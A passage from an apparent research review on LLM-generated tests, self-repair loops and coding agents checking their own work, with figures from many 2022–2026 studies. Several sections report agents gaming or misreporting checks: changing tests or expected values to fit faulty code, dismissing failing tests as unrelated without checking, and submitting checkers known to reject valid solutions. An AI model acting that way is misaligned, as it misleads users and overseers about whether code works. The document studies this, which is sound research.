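Much of the harm from a misguided test comes later, when somebody corrects the fault and the test fails. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, simulated this with 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They planted small faults in or near the changed code, and kept only those that the library's own tests missed and that a model could detect when shown both versions. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, with six rounds to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines.

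Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests were misguided and 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so calling the function normally raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the misguided tests expected an error.

Charoosaei and colleagues point out that part of this imbalance comes from the rule that a test must pass, which is the Regression Only Trap again. The tests that detected the fault still failed after six rounds, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of copying with the effect of this rule. Konstantinou and colleagues had no such rule and still found a loss, so copying doesn't depend on it.

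Charoosaei and colleagues then carried each fault and its misguided test forward through up to 49 later changes to the library. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A generated test began to detect the fault in only seven of 2,480 cases. The libraries' own tests at some point exposed 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

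In a harsher simulation, faults accumulated, with as many as 24 in one library at a time. By the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced the faulty behavior.

These figures show that ordinary development rarely removes a misguided test by accident. They are weaker evidence of how long such tests last in practice, because the simulation planted the fault again in every later version and assumed that nobody had reviewed the tests. The planted faults were also artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious.

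### Mistakes that survive a fresh session

The studies differ in how well they separate copying from shared misreadings. Zhao and colleagues used human developers' mistakes, and Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults by fixed rules. Neither kind of fault came from the model misreading a task, so these experiments mainly measure the influence of the code. Konstantinou and colleagues used the models' own mistakes, so both copying and shared misreadings could have affected the tests. But they changed only the context, so the gap between 25% and 14% isolates the effect of seeing the code.

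The remaining 75% of faults, which tests from the task alone also missed, must include any shared misreadings. They also include faults that no test triggered and expected results that were wrong in some other way, and the published figures don't show how many there are of each. To find out, an experiment could hide the code and compare the same model's tests with tests from a different source on the same faults. (A later section covers separate verifying agents.)

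The closest evidence comes from the prompts in which Zhao and colleagues gave the models neither the method's code nor a description of it. The models still wrote 64 misguided tests on average, compared with 138 when they saw the faulty code and 16 when they saw the corrected code. They could not have copied the wrong behaviour from the method itself, so unless they inferred it from the surrounding class, they independently expected the same behaviour that a developer had once programmed by mistake.

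Huang and colleagues found that replacing correct code with wrong code lowered the accuracy of a model's tests by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written both programs. One might expect a model's own code to mislead it more, since copying and shared misreadings could then add up. However, the comparison probably leaves out the tasks that a model consistently misreads, because a model can supply both a correct and a wrong program only for a task that it sometimes gets right.

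*Built on Broken Assumptions* showed that test suites written from the specification alone can still miss many wrong programs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which used faulty programs written by five models, likewise found that a written specification improved fault detection but did not make the tests reliable.

It isn't clear whether stronger models are less likely to copy bugs from the code into their tests. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between a model's coding ability and how easily wrong code misled it. Zhao and colleagues found that models that wrote a larger share of fault-detecting tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code (r = 0.72). A model that understands code well may be better at working out what faulty code will return. But the models in Zhao's study had no task description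 that could have contradicted the code.

The newer experiments did not include the strongest models of 2026. Charoosaei and colleagues used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and Konstantinou and colleagues mostly used small or inexpensive models. A stronger model that sees both the specification and the faulty code might notice the mismatch, but none of these experiments tested this.

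## Experiments on whether feedback improves tests and repairs

An agent can use tests it wrote itself to choose among several candidate programs or to repair a single one. Wrong tests do more harm in repair, where one wrong expected result can lead the agent to break a correct program, than in selection, where each test is one vote among many.

### Choosing among candidate programs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write up to 100 programs for most tasks. In separate prompts, which showed an empty function instead of code, the same model wrote many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and puts the programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. It then scores each group as

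score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

and submits a program from the group with the highest score. In the paper's own example, two programs that pass three tests score 6 and beat a single program that passes four.

With the OpenAI model code-davinci-002, CodeT chose a correct program for 65.8% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 47.0% for a program picked at random. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group, without counting tests, gave 55.1%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92% of the problems, so CodeT sometimes missed a correct program. On much harder contest problems, it raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

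The score rests on two assumptions: that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. A task that invites one particular misreading breaks the second. Suppose the shop's function takes a list of prices, so that many different baskets come to exactly 50. The model writes five programs and 11 tests with such baskets:

| Programs | Tests they pass | Score |
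|---|---|---|
| Three with `>` (wrong) | Five that expect a fee of 5 | 15 |
| Two with `>=` (right) | Six that expect a fee of 0 | 12 |

CodeT submits a wrong program even though most of the tests are right. More tests can make this worse. Ten more tests at other totals, which all five programs pass, would change the scores to 45 and 32, because each shared test counts three times for the larger group and twice for the smaller one. Wrong programs may well agree like this, since the faulty programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment often failed on the same inputs.

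Voting by generated tests is still hard to beat. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of choosing among 18 programs. Its method beat the older tool SkyCoder with every model, but was only "competitive or superior" to picking the program that agreed most with generated tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea by using agreement with candidate programs to discard invalid tests. In the shop example, a filter that kept only the top group's tests would discard the six correct ones.

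### Repair when the tests are correct

Choosing helps only if at least one candidate is right, whereas repair can produce a right program from a wrong one. The usual loop is:

```
write a program
repeat until it passes or the budget runs out:
    run the tests
    send back the program and the error message
    ask what went wrong, and for a corrected program
```

Early experiments supplied correct tests, so they measured only how well a model could use them. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with using the same number of attempts to write new ones. On a set of coding problems called APPS, GPT-4 did about 5% better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 new programs. It did about 3% worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each than when it wrote 22 new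 ones. GPT-4's diagnosis of failures seemed to be the weak point, because the share of repairs that passed rose from 33% to 53% when people explained them instead.

Later models repair more reliably. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five attempts. Pass rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP, mostly in the first two repairs. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns the wrong result. Arimbur used the same tests for feedback and for scoring, so an incorrect repair that passed those tests would have counted as a success.

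A repair prompt contains the failed program as well as feedback from the test run, and including that program may be a handicap. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated the effects of the two, using three very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). The experiment used 290 task-model pairs on which eight earlier attempts had all failed, and each condition got the same number of new attempts. One condition was a placebo that replaced the facts from the test run with general remarks in the same format.

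| Added to the task description | Solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and general remarks (placebo) | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

Showing a model its own failed program made its next attempt worse than a fresh start, and adding real test results only brought it back to the same level. The advantage of real results over the placebo reversed in a small additional sample, and models this small may not be able to make much use of an error message. But the design shows why a repair loop should be compared with fresh attempts as well as with the first program.

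### Repair when the model also writes the tests

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied how models repair programs when they aren't given correct tests. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests from the task description, then repaired the program for up to two rounds. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback. In the first, the model learned only that its program had failed. In the second, it also saw the input, the expected output and the actual output. In the third, it saw the values of the variables after each block of code, but neither the expected output nor whether the test had passed.

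The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds. The basic problems are from HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many hidden tests as HumanEval, and the competition problems are from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | First program | Pass or fail | Full details | Intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Basic problems* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
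| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| *Competition problems* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

On the basic problems, every model scored lower after repairing its program to satisfy its own tests. Correct tests with full details raised the same scores by 2 to 8 points, so the models could repair programs well enough.

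The self-written tests were often wrong. On HumanEval, about 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of its ten-test suites contained no error. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 85% and 45%. If GPT-4o's errors had been spread evenly, only about 34% of its suites would have been error-free, so the errors must cluster on certain tasks. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, the share of error-free suites fell to 48%, and its repaired programs got slightly worse.

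In one case, GPT-4o had written a correct program, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. The model changed the program to match the test when given the full details of the failure, but left the program unchanged when given only the intermediate values.

How often a failed test points to a real fault depends on how often the first program is right. Suppose a suite rejects 80% of wrong programs and 40% of right ones. If 90 of 100 programs are right, 36 right programs and 8 wrong ones fail, so only 18% of failures point to a real fault. If 40 are right, 16 right programs and 48 wrong ones fail, so 75% do. Chen and colleagues likewise found that most programs that failed the self-written tests were correct on the basic problems, while most were wrong on the competition problems. This probably explains why GPT-4o gained from pass-or-fail feedback only on the harder set.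 A model that gets better at writing programs therefore also needs to get better at writing tests, or a smaller share of its test failures will point to real faults.

Intermediate values seem to do less harm because they contain no wrong answer for the model to copy. The evidence that they help is weak. On the basic problems, a gain of 0.6 points is a single problem, and on the competition problems the gains range from two to seven problems out of 450.

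Another option is to train a model to treat its tests as possibly wrong. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 7 billion parameters in two roles. The "Auditor" reads a program and writes a test to break it, and the "Fixer" revises the program. In one example, the program must calculate how far each lantern has to shine to light a whole street. A faulty program never checks the start of the street, so for a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, it returns 1 instead of 8. The Auditor can detect the missing check from the code and write a test with all the lanterns at the far end.

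The Auditor's expected output may be wrong, so the training treats it as a hint. It rewards the Fixer for passing hidden correct tests, whether or not the Fixer's code produces the output the Auditor expected. The trained model solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four sets of contest problems, over a third more than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. Both roles learned from reference solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn these roles from its own tests alone.

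### Stronger models, better tests

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and newer ones write much better tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B to repair real bugs in open-source projects. One session reads the bug report and the faulty code and writes a test, which qualifies only if it fails on the faulty code. A separate session then repairs the code, with up to five revisions, but cannot change the test. If no test qualifies, the first repair stands. In the TDD-Agent loop of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, the agent may revise both the test and the code.

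In one example from the web framework Django, the first repair checked an argument's type only if Python counted the argument as true. An empty list counts as false, so the repair didn't check its type. The generated test used an empty list and failed, which led the agent to the right condition.

The table gives the percentage of bugs that the agents fixed, according to the hidden tests. In the last column, the feedback came from the benchmark's own correct tests.

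| Repair agent and benchmark | No supplied test | Qwen's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

GPT-5.6 gained 4 points on SWE-bench Verified from tests it had written in a separate session. Qwen lost 4 points with its own tests and gained 4 with GPT-5.6's. Tao and colleagues also found that 88% of GPT-5.6's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 22% of Qwen's. The agent could submit a repair that still failed the test, and sometimes no test qualified, which may explain why Qwen's many bad tests didn't lower its score further.

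Part of GPT-5.6's gain may come from the extra revisions, since the baseline got none and the comparison did not equalise computing time. This is less of a concern for the 8-point gap between Qwen's results with the two sets of tests, because both used the same repair agent and limit on revisions. Training Qwen on reference repairs to write better tests narrowed the gap. After training, 62% of its tests met the same standard, and they raised the original repair agent's score from 61.2% to 64.1%.

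The gain on SWE-bench Pro was less than a point, although correct tests added almost 12. Each generated test targets a single behaviour, but bugs in Pro typically have three hidden tests of the requested behaviour, compared with one in Verified. A repair can therefore pass the generated test without implementing everything requested. Tao and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

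Wrong tests still lead recent systems to break working programs. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) used generated tests to repair programs with security requirements. For four open-weight models, this raised the average score for code that was both secure and functional by 2.6%. The tests triggered repairs to between 259 and 385 of each model's 595 programs, but to only 73 of Sonnet 5.5's. In four cases on one task, a program that passed the benchmark's tests failed a generated security test, and the repair that satisfied the generated test made the program fail the benchmark. The system kept such repairs because it measured improvement only by its own tests.

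The choice of test writer also matters when tests decide which repairs to accept. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs to code that breaks when a library changes. It found that tests written by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for tests by a separate writer with the same instructions.

### Whether feedback improves the tests themselves

Feedback can also make tests worse. Li (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, describes how repeated repair pushes a model towards assertions that are easier to satisfy but catch fewer faults. Scores can also rise without the tests improving if the model's revisions exploit a flaw in the scoring method.

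*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second problem in tests for programming-contest tasks, which have many right and wrong submissions on record. A model read each task, with up to three examples, and wrote up to three tests. The researchers used half of the wrong submissions to select the best tests, then measured how many of the other half those tests caught.

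They used two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and first checked the models' expected outputs. They did this on 114 "external" tasks, which came from a different source than the tasks used to develop the method. They compared the expected outputs with the outputs of three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three programs agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected outputs matched the programs' only 28% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's only 50%.

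A common way around such errors is to discard the model's expected output, run one accepted program on the input, and treat its answer as correct. This goes wrong when the input breaks the rules of the problem. The shop's rule was not meant to cover negative orders, so an order of −10 has no correct shipping fee. If the accepted program returns 5 and another program stops with an error, the test still counts the other program as faulty. A loop that searches for inputs on which many programs "fail" tends to collect inputs like this one.

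To measure the effect, Liang and colleagues selected tests with a single accepted program as the oracle. They then ran the other accepted programs on the same inputs and removed any test on which one of them disagreed with the oracle or did not finish. They applied this audit to a simple form of test evolution, which adds six altered copies of the model's inputs to the original three. The table shows the gain over the original inputs in the share of wrong submissions caught, in percentage points. The last column compares evolution with asking the model for inputs two more times from scratch, which also gives nine inputs.

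| Tasks and model | Gain with one oracle | Gain after audit | Inflation | Evolution minus fresh requests, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | −18.8 |
| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.4 | −1.5 | 14.9 | −9.7 |
| External, Qwen2.5 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 9.5 | −10.9 |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 10.4 | −6.0 |

Most of the apparent progress was therefore an artefact of the oracle, and independent requests beat evolution every time. Adding one more accepted program cut the apparent gain to about 4 points. Two doctoral students in software engineering judged 300 of the inputs that the audit had rejected, without knowing the inputs' source. They agreed that an estimated 94% broke the problem's rules and that 4% were valid, so the audit rejects a few good tests.

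The researchers also built a proper feedback loop of three rounds. In the later rounds, the prompt listed the model's earlier inputs, which wrong submissions each had caught, and which were still uncaught. The placebo version kept the rounds, the layout and the number of submissions caught, but scrambled which input had caught which submission. If the model learns from the details of its results, it should do better with the real list. This is the share of wrong submissions caught, after the audit:

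| Tasks and model | Independent requests | Placebo feedback | Real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, Qwen2.5 | 23.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 21.2% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Held-out, Qwen2.5 | 42.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% |
| Held-out, Qwen3.5 | 49.9% | 54.4% | 54.7% |

The weaker model did worse with feedback and the stronger one did better, but scrambled feedback, the placebo, had almost the same effect. Most of the change therefore came from the longer conversation or from the running totals. In the later rounds, the weaker model often lost the required format, and only about a quarter of its replies on the external tasks were usable.

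On the 138 held-out tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 points for Qwen2.5 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 3.88) and by 0.28 points for Qwen3.5 (−1.41 to 2.03). Liang and colleagues had set 2 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Neither interval lies wholly above 2 or wholly between −2 and 2, so they treat the question as unresolved. When they compared equal numbers of usable inputs, the differences were −0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5.

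The feedback in this experiment also contained very little information. The prompt identified the wrong submissions only by arbitrary labels and never showed their code or outputs, so being told that an input caught "fault 7" was of little use to the model. AdverTest, which shows the model the surviving mutants, detected more faults with those details than without them. That comparison had no placebo, but it suggests that more detailed feedback could do better than the scrambled list did.

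Both models are small by current standards and come from the same family, and all the tasks are contest problems. The researchers also changed the protocol during the study. They designed the placebo for the external tasks after seeing how the real loop performed on them. For the held-out tasks, they had planned to require 20 wrong submissions per problem, but too few problems qualified, so they lowered the minimum to 18 before running either model. They present the feedback results as diagnostic, not as confirmation that detailed feedback does or doesn't work.

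## Studies of coding agents testing their own work

In the experiments so far, researchers set the testing procedure, such as ten tests per program or two rounds of repair. In ordinary use, a coding agent decides for itself how many tests to write, if any, and when the results are good enough to stop.

### How agents test when the choice is theirs

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In 3,000 of these runs, six models each attempted every issue with no tool except a command line. The prompt advised them to test edge cases but left the rest to them. The researchers counted how often each model created a new test file:

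| Model | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never created a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5, which usually created one. This comparison doesn't show much about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Each model created test files only slightly more often, if at all, for the issues it solved than for those it didn't. The largest gap was for DeepSeek, which created them for 92% of solved issues and 83% of unsolved ones.

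Many of these files did little testing in the strict sense. Excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files to analyse, the models' files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the run and only 8,796 assertions. A line such as `print(result)` contains no expected result, so the agent reads the output and decides whether it looks right. Printing avoids the wrong expected values that led models to break correct programs in the repair experiments. But the agent still needs to know the right answer, and a print statement can't fail when someone later breaks the code.

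In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file per issue and two others to write none.

| Model and instruction | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
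| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes in solved issues is statistically significant. However, Kimi's interval extends to a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 issues, so the experiment doesn't show that the test files were useless. DeepSeek stopped writing them on 373 issues, of which it newly solved 28 and newly failed 49. That looks like a real loss, but DeepSeek's own behaviour determined which issues were in this group, so the comparison is less fair than the overall one. Input token use clearly fell without test files, by 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek.

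GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it gained 27 issues and lost 27 others. Much of that change may be chance, since each issue had only one run under each prompt.

The experiment measures only the effect of adding new test files to whatever other checks an agent makes, and for these models that effect was small or uncertain. It doesn't measure the value of testing in general, because agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or type a quick check into the command line.

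### Whether a pass predicts a right program

If passing tests are good evidence that code is correct, code that passes an agent's own tests should do much better on hidden tests than the agent's code overall. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of this so far. It splits the histories of 73 features from real projects into 2 to 10 stages each, 263 in all. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, the second adds one that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets users supply files.

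For each stage, the agent receives written requirements and the exact names and signatures to use. It builds on its own earlier code and never learns how it did on the hidden tests. Ten agents attempted every task. The researchers then compared the last test command in each stage with the hidden tests of that stage's new behaviour. (The last command may have run some of the project's existing tests as well as the agent's own.)

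| Agent's model | Stages that ended on a pass | Hidden tests passed after a pass | Hidden tests passed after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 70.0% | 57.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 65.8% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 77.6% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
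| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 68.4% | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All ten | 73.8% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

(The last column is unreliable for Grok and Gemini, which each had fewer than 20 stages that ended on a failure.)

Across all stages, the code passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time. When the agent's last test passed, the figure was only 2.3 points higher. These figures imply that agents ended on a pass in about 77% of the stages they got right (t in the earlier formula) and about 70% of those they got wrong (f), so such a pass multiplies the odds that the code is right by about 1.1. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, the code was almost equally likely to pass the hidden tests whether the last test passed or failed.

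Differences between tasks could distort the comparison, for example if agents skip testing on easy stages. Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task, using the 161 stages where some agents ended on a pass and others on a failure. The hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time after a pass and 47.9% after a failure, so the gap remained small.

After a failed stage, 22.6% of next stages passed the hidden tests. Among the 713 of these next stages where the agent's own last test passed, the rate was 24.5%. After a successful stage, the corresponding rates were 70.2% and 71.3%. Most of this drop after a failure comes from the faulty code the agent was building on, not from worse tests. The previous stage's result was therefore a far better guide to whether a stage would pass the hidden tests than the agent's latest test result. The agent isn't told whether the previous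 stage failed, and it didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. In the 50 stages where an agent did notice, it repaired the error 34 times.

A failing test was weak evidence partly because agents explained it away. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, agents said the failure was unrelated to their change or older than it. They had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages. Some of the unchecked explanations were presumably right, since real projects contain tests that already fail.

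How much the agent's checks covered mattered more than whether they passed. In 68.4% of stages, the checks covered every acceptance criterion in the requirements. When agents were again compared on the same stage, the hidden tests passed 50.4% of the time if the checks covered every criterion and 38.5% if they covered only some. This 12-point gap is more than twice the gap between checks that passed and checks that failed.

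But covering every criterion doesn't ensure that the expected results are right. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, checked every criterion, finished with a passing test run and still failed the hidden tests. More than half of these failures involved wrong logic or a misread specification. Vague requirements explain few of these errors. In a sample of 60, the specifications stated the missed behaviour in 34 cases and implied it in 12, while the other 14 depended on conventions in the existing code.

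Self-written tests rarely catch some kinds of mistakes. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not even compile, usually because the agent's code lacked a name the tests called or used the wrong types. Three quarters of the missing names were in the specification for that stage or an earlier one. An agent that gives a function the wrong name will probably use the same name in its tests, which will then pass.

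A stage fails if the code misses a single case in the hidden tests, and the original developers changed a median of 426 lines per stage, so a passing self-test might be better at predicting that the code is mostly right than that it is entirely right. Three language models classified what the agents had done in each stage. One of the researchers labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with 89% to 97% of them, depending on the question.

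### How wrong code gets past an agent's own tests

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked more closely at what was wrong with agents' tests. Their 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems. One system, SimpleAgent, accepted a program only if the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error.

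Of the 501 programs that met SimpleAgent's condition, 355 (71%) were right. Running code did help overall, since the same models got 70% of all SimpleAgent attempts right, compared with 59% when they wrote the program in one go without running anything.

Across the two systems, agents submitted 249 wrong programs. Language models sorted these by what had gone wrong in the agent's checking, often giving one program several labels:

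| Weakness in the agent's checking | Wrong programs (of 249) |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 182 |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 |
| Code and expected results shared an error or unchecked assumption | 71 |
| Agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 15 |
| Assertions were too loose | 11 |

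GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

The 71 programs in the third row show this subject's central problem in real agent runs. One task was to write a program that calculates the stress in a metal bar that hardens as it deforms. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results in its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In a similar task, Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected stress in its test with a calculation that matched its faulty program, creating a misguided test.

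Tests that missed relevant cases were more than twice as common as errors shared by the code and the tests' expected results, so better test inputs might have exposed a weakness in most of the wrong programs. That may change as models improve. Tests missed relevant cases in 59 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 68 wrong programs (87%) and 10 of Claude Opus 5's 19 (53%). The code and expected results shared an error in 11 of Luna's (16%) and 7 of Opus's (37%). These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a stronger model's remaining mistakes more often come from misunderstanding the task.

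Hamdi and colleagues analysed only failures, so the 71 cases can't provide a false pass rate. Many of the 677 right programs may also have had narrow tests, and nobody checked. The labels are rough too. Three models gave identical labels for only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model decided the rest. All four also knew that each program was wrong, which may have made it easier to find fault with its tests. (The study's best results came from giving the testing to a second agent, an approach that a later section covers.)

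Agents can also try out a test many times and still miss the one case that would expose a mistake in it. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote checkers for 222 tasks, such as repairing code or handling a bank customer's request. Each checker had to accept every valid solution to its task and reject every invalid one. The agents tried out their checkers on their own solutions, and the researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions.

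When all the models used the same agent system, GPT-6 Astra scored best. Its checkers rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Yin and colleagues could break down some records by task, covering nine of the models. In those records, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they were given.

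Yin and colleagues read 16 of GPT-6 Astra's faulty checkers to find out why the agent's own tests had not exposed them. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that satisfied the checker's mistaken rule, which the researchers call confirmatory self-testing. For one Django fault, the checker rejected valid repairs that edited `__init__.py`, but the agent had tested it only with a repair to `query.py`. The agent kept fixing technical problems until the test gave the right verdict, and testing with more repairs to `query.py` would not have revealed the mistake.

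In the other eight cases, the agent never got its checker to accept a valid solution. It acknowledged this in its final message and submitted the checker anyway. The researchers chose the 16 checkers to explain known failures, so the even split does not indicate how common each pattern is.

An agent that runs its tests only on its own program has no reason to notice that they would reject other correct programs. Suppose its shipping function returns the text "5.00" and its tests require exactly that, although the shop's specification also allows the number 5. The tests pass, and the unnecessary requirement causes trouble only when somebody rewrites the function.

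Writing a reliable checker is hard for people too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the benchmark material had defects. In 35 of the 45, the benchmark's checker counted skipped tests as passes.

### How strong a test suite agents can write

The tests in these studies were by-products of another job, and an agent might do better if asked only for a thorough suite. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The agents did not see the programs. The researchers then measured each suite's mutation score, with mutants that each break a single requirement. They built them roughly as follows:

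```
for each section of the specification:
    choose up to six reference tests of behaviour it describes
    for each chosen test:
        have an agent alter the program so that this test fails
        and, if possible, every other reference test still passes
    keep the three best mutants and refine them further
drop any mutant that its own test does not kill,
    or that more than 20% of the other tests kill
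```

This produced an average of 74 mutants per program. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test detects the fault, out of a median of 679 tests per program. A suite therefore gains little from testing the main features repeatedly, because it has to cover the particular requirement that each mutant breaks.

In a separate exercise, the same agents wrote programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on them.

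| Model | Mutants killed | Generated tests that the real program passes | Reference tests that the model's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

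On average, the real program passed 88% of the generated tests, so most of the expected results were right, while the agents' own programs passed 82% of the reference tests. Even so, a small share of wrong tests adds up in a large suite. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain, so at 96.1% a typical suite of about 600 would include roughly two dozen that a correct program fails. An agent using that suite on its own code would have to work out which failures to ignore. (Mutants killed only by such wrong tests did not count towards the scores.)

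Most of the missed mutants seem to have escaped because the tests lacked the inputs needed to expose them. For example, one mutant of the code-search tool ast-grep ignored the second file given to a command that accepts several. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed it. Other tests checked too little of the output. Another ast-grep mutant produced a script for a different command shell from the one requested, but Claude Opus 5's test still passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the tool's commands.

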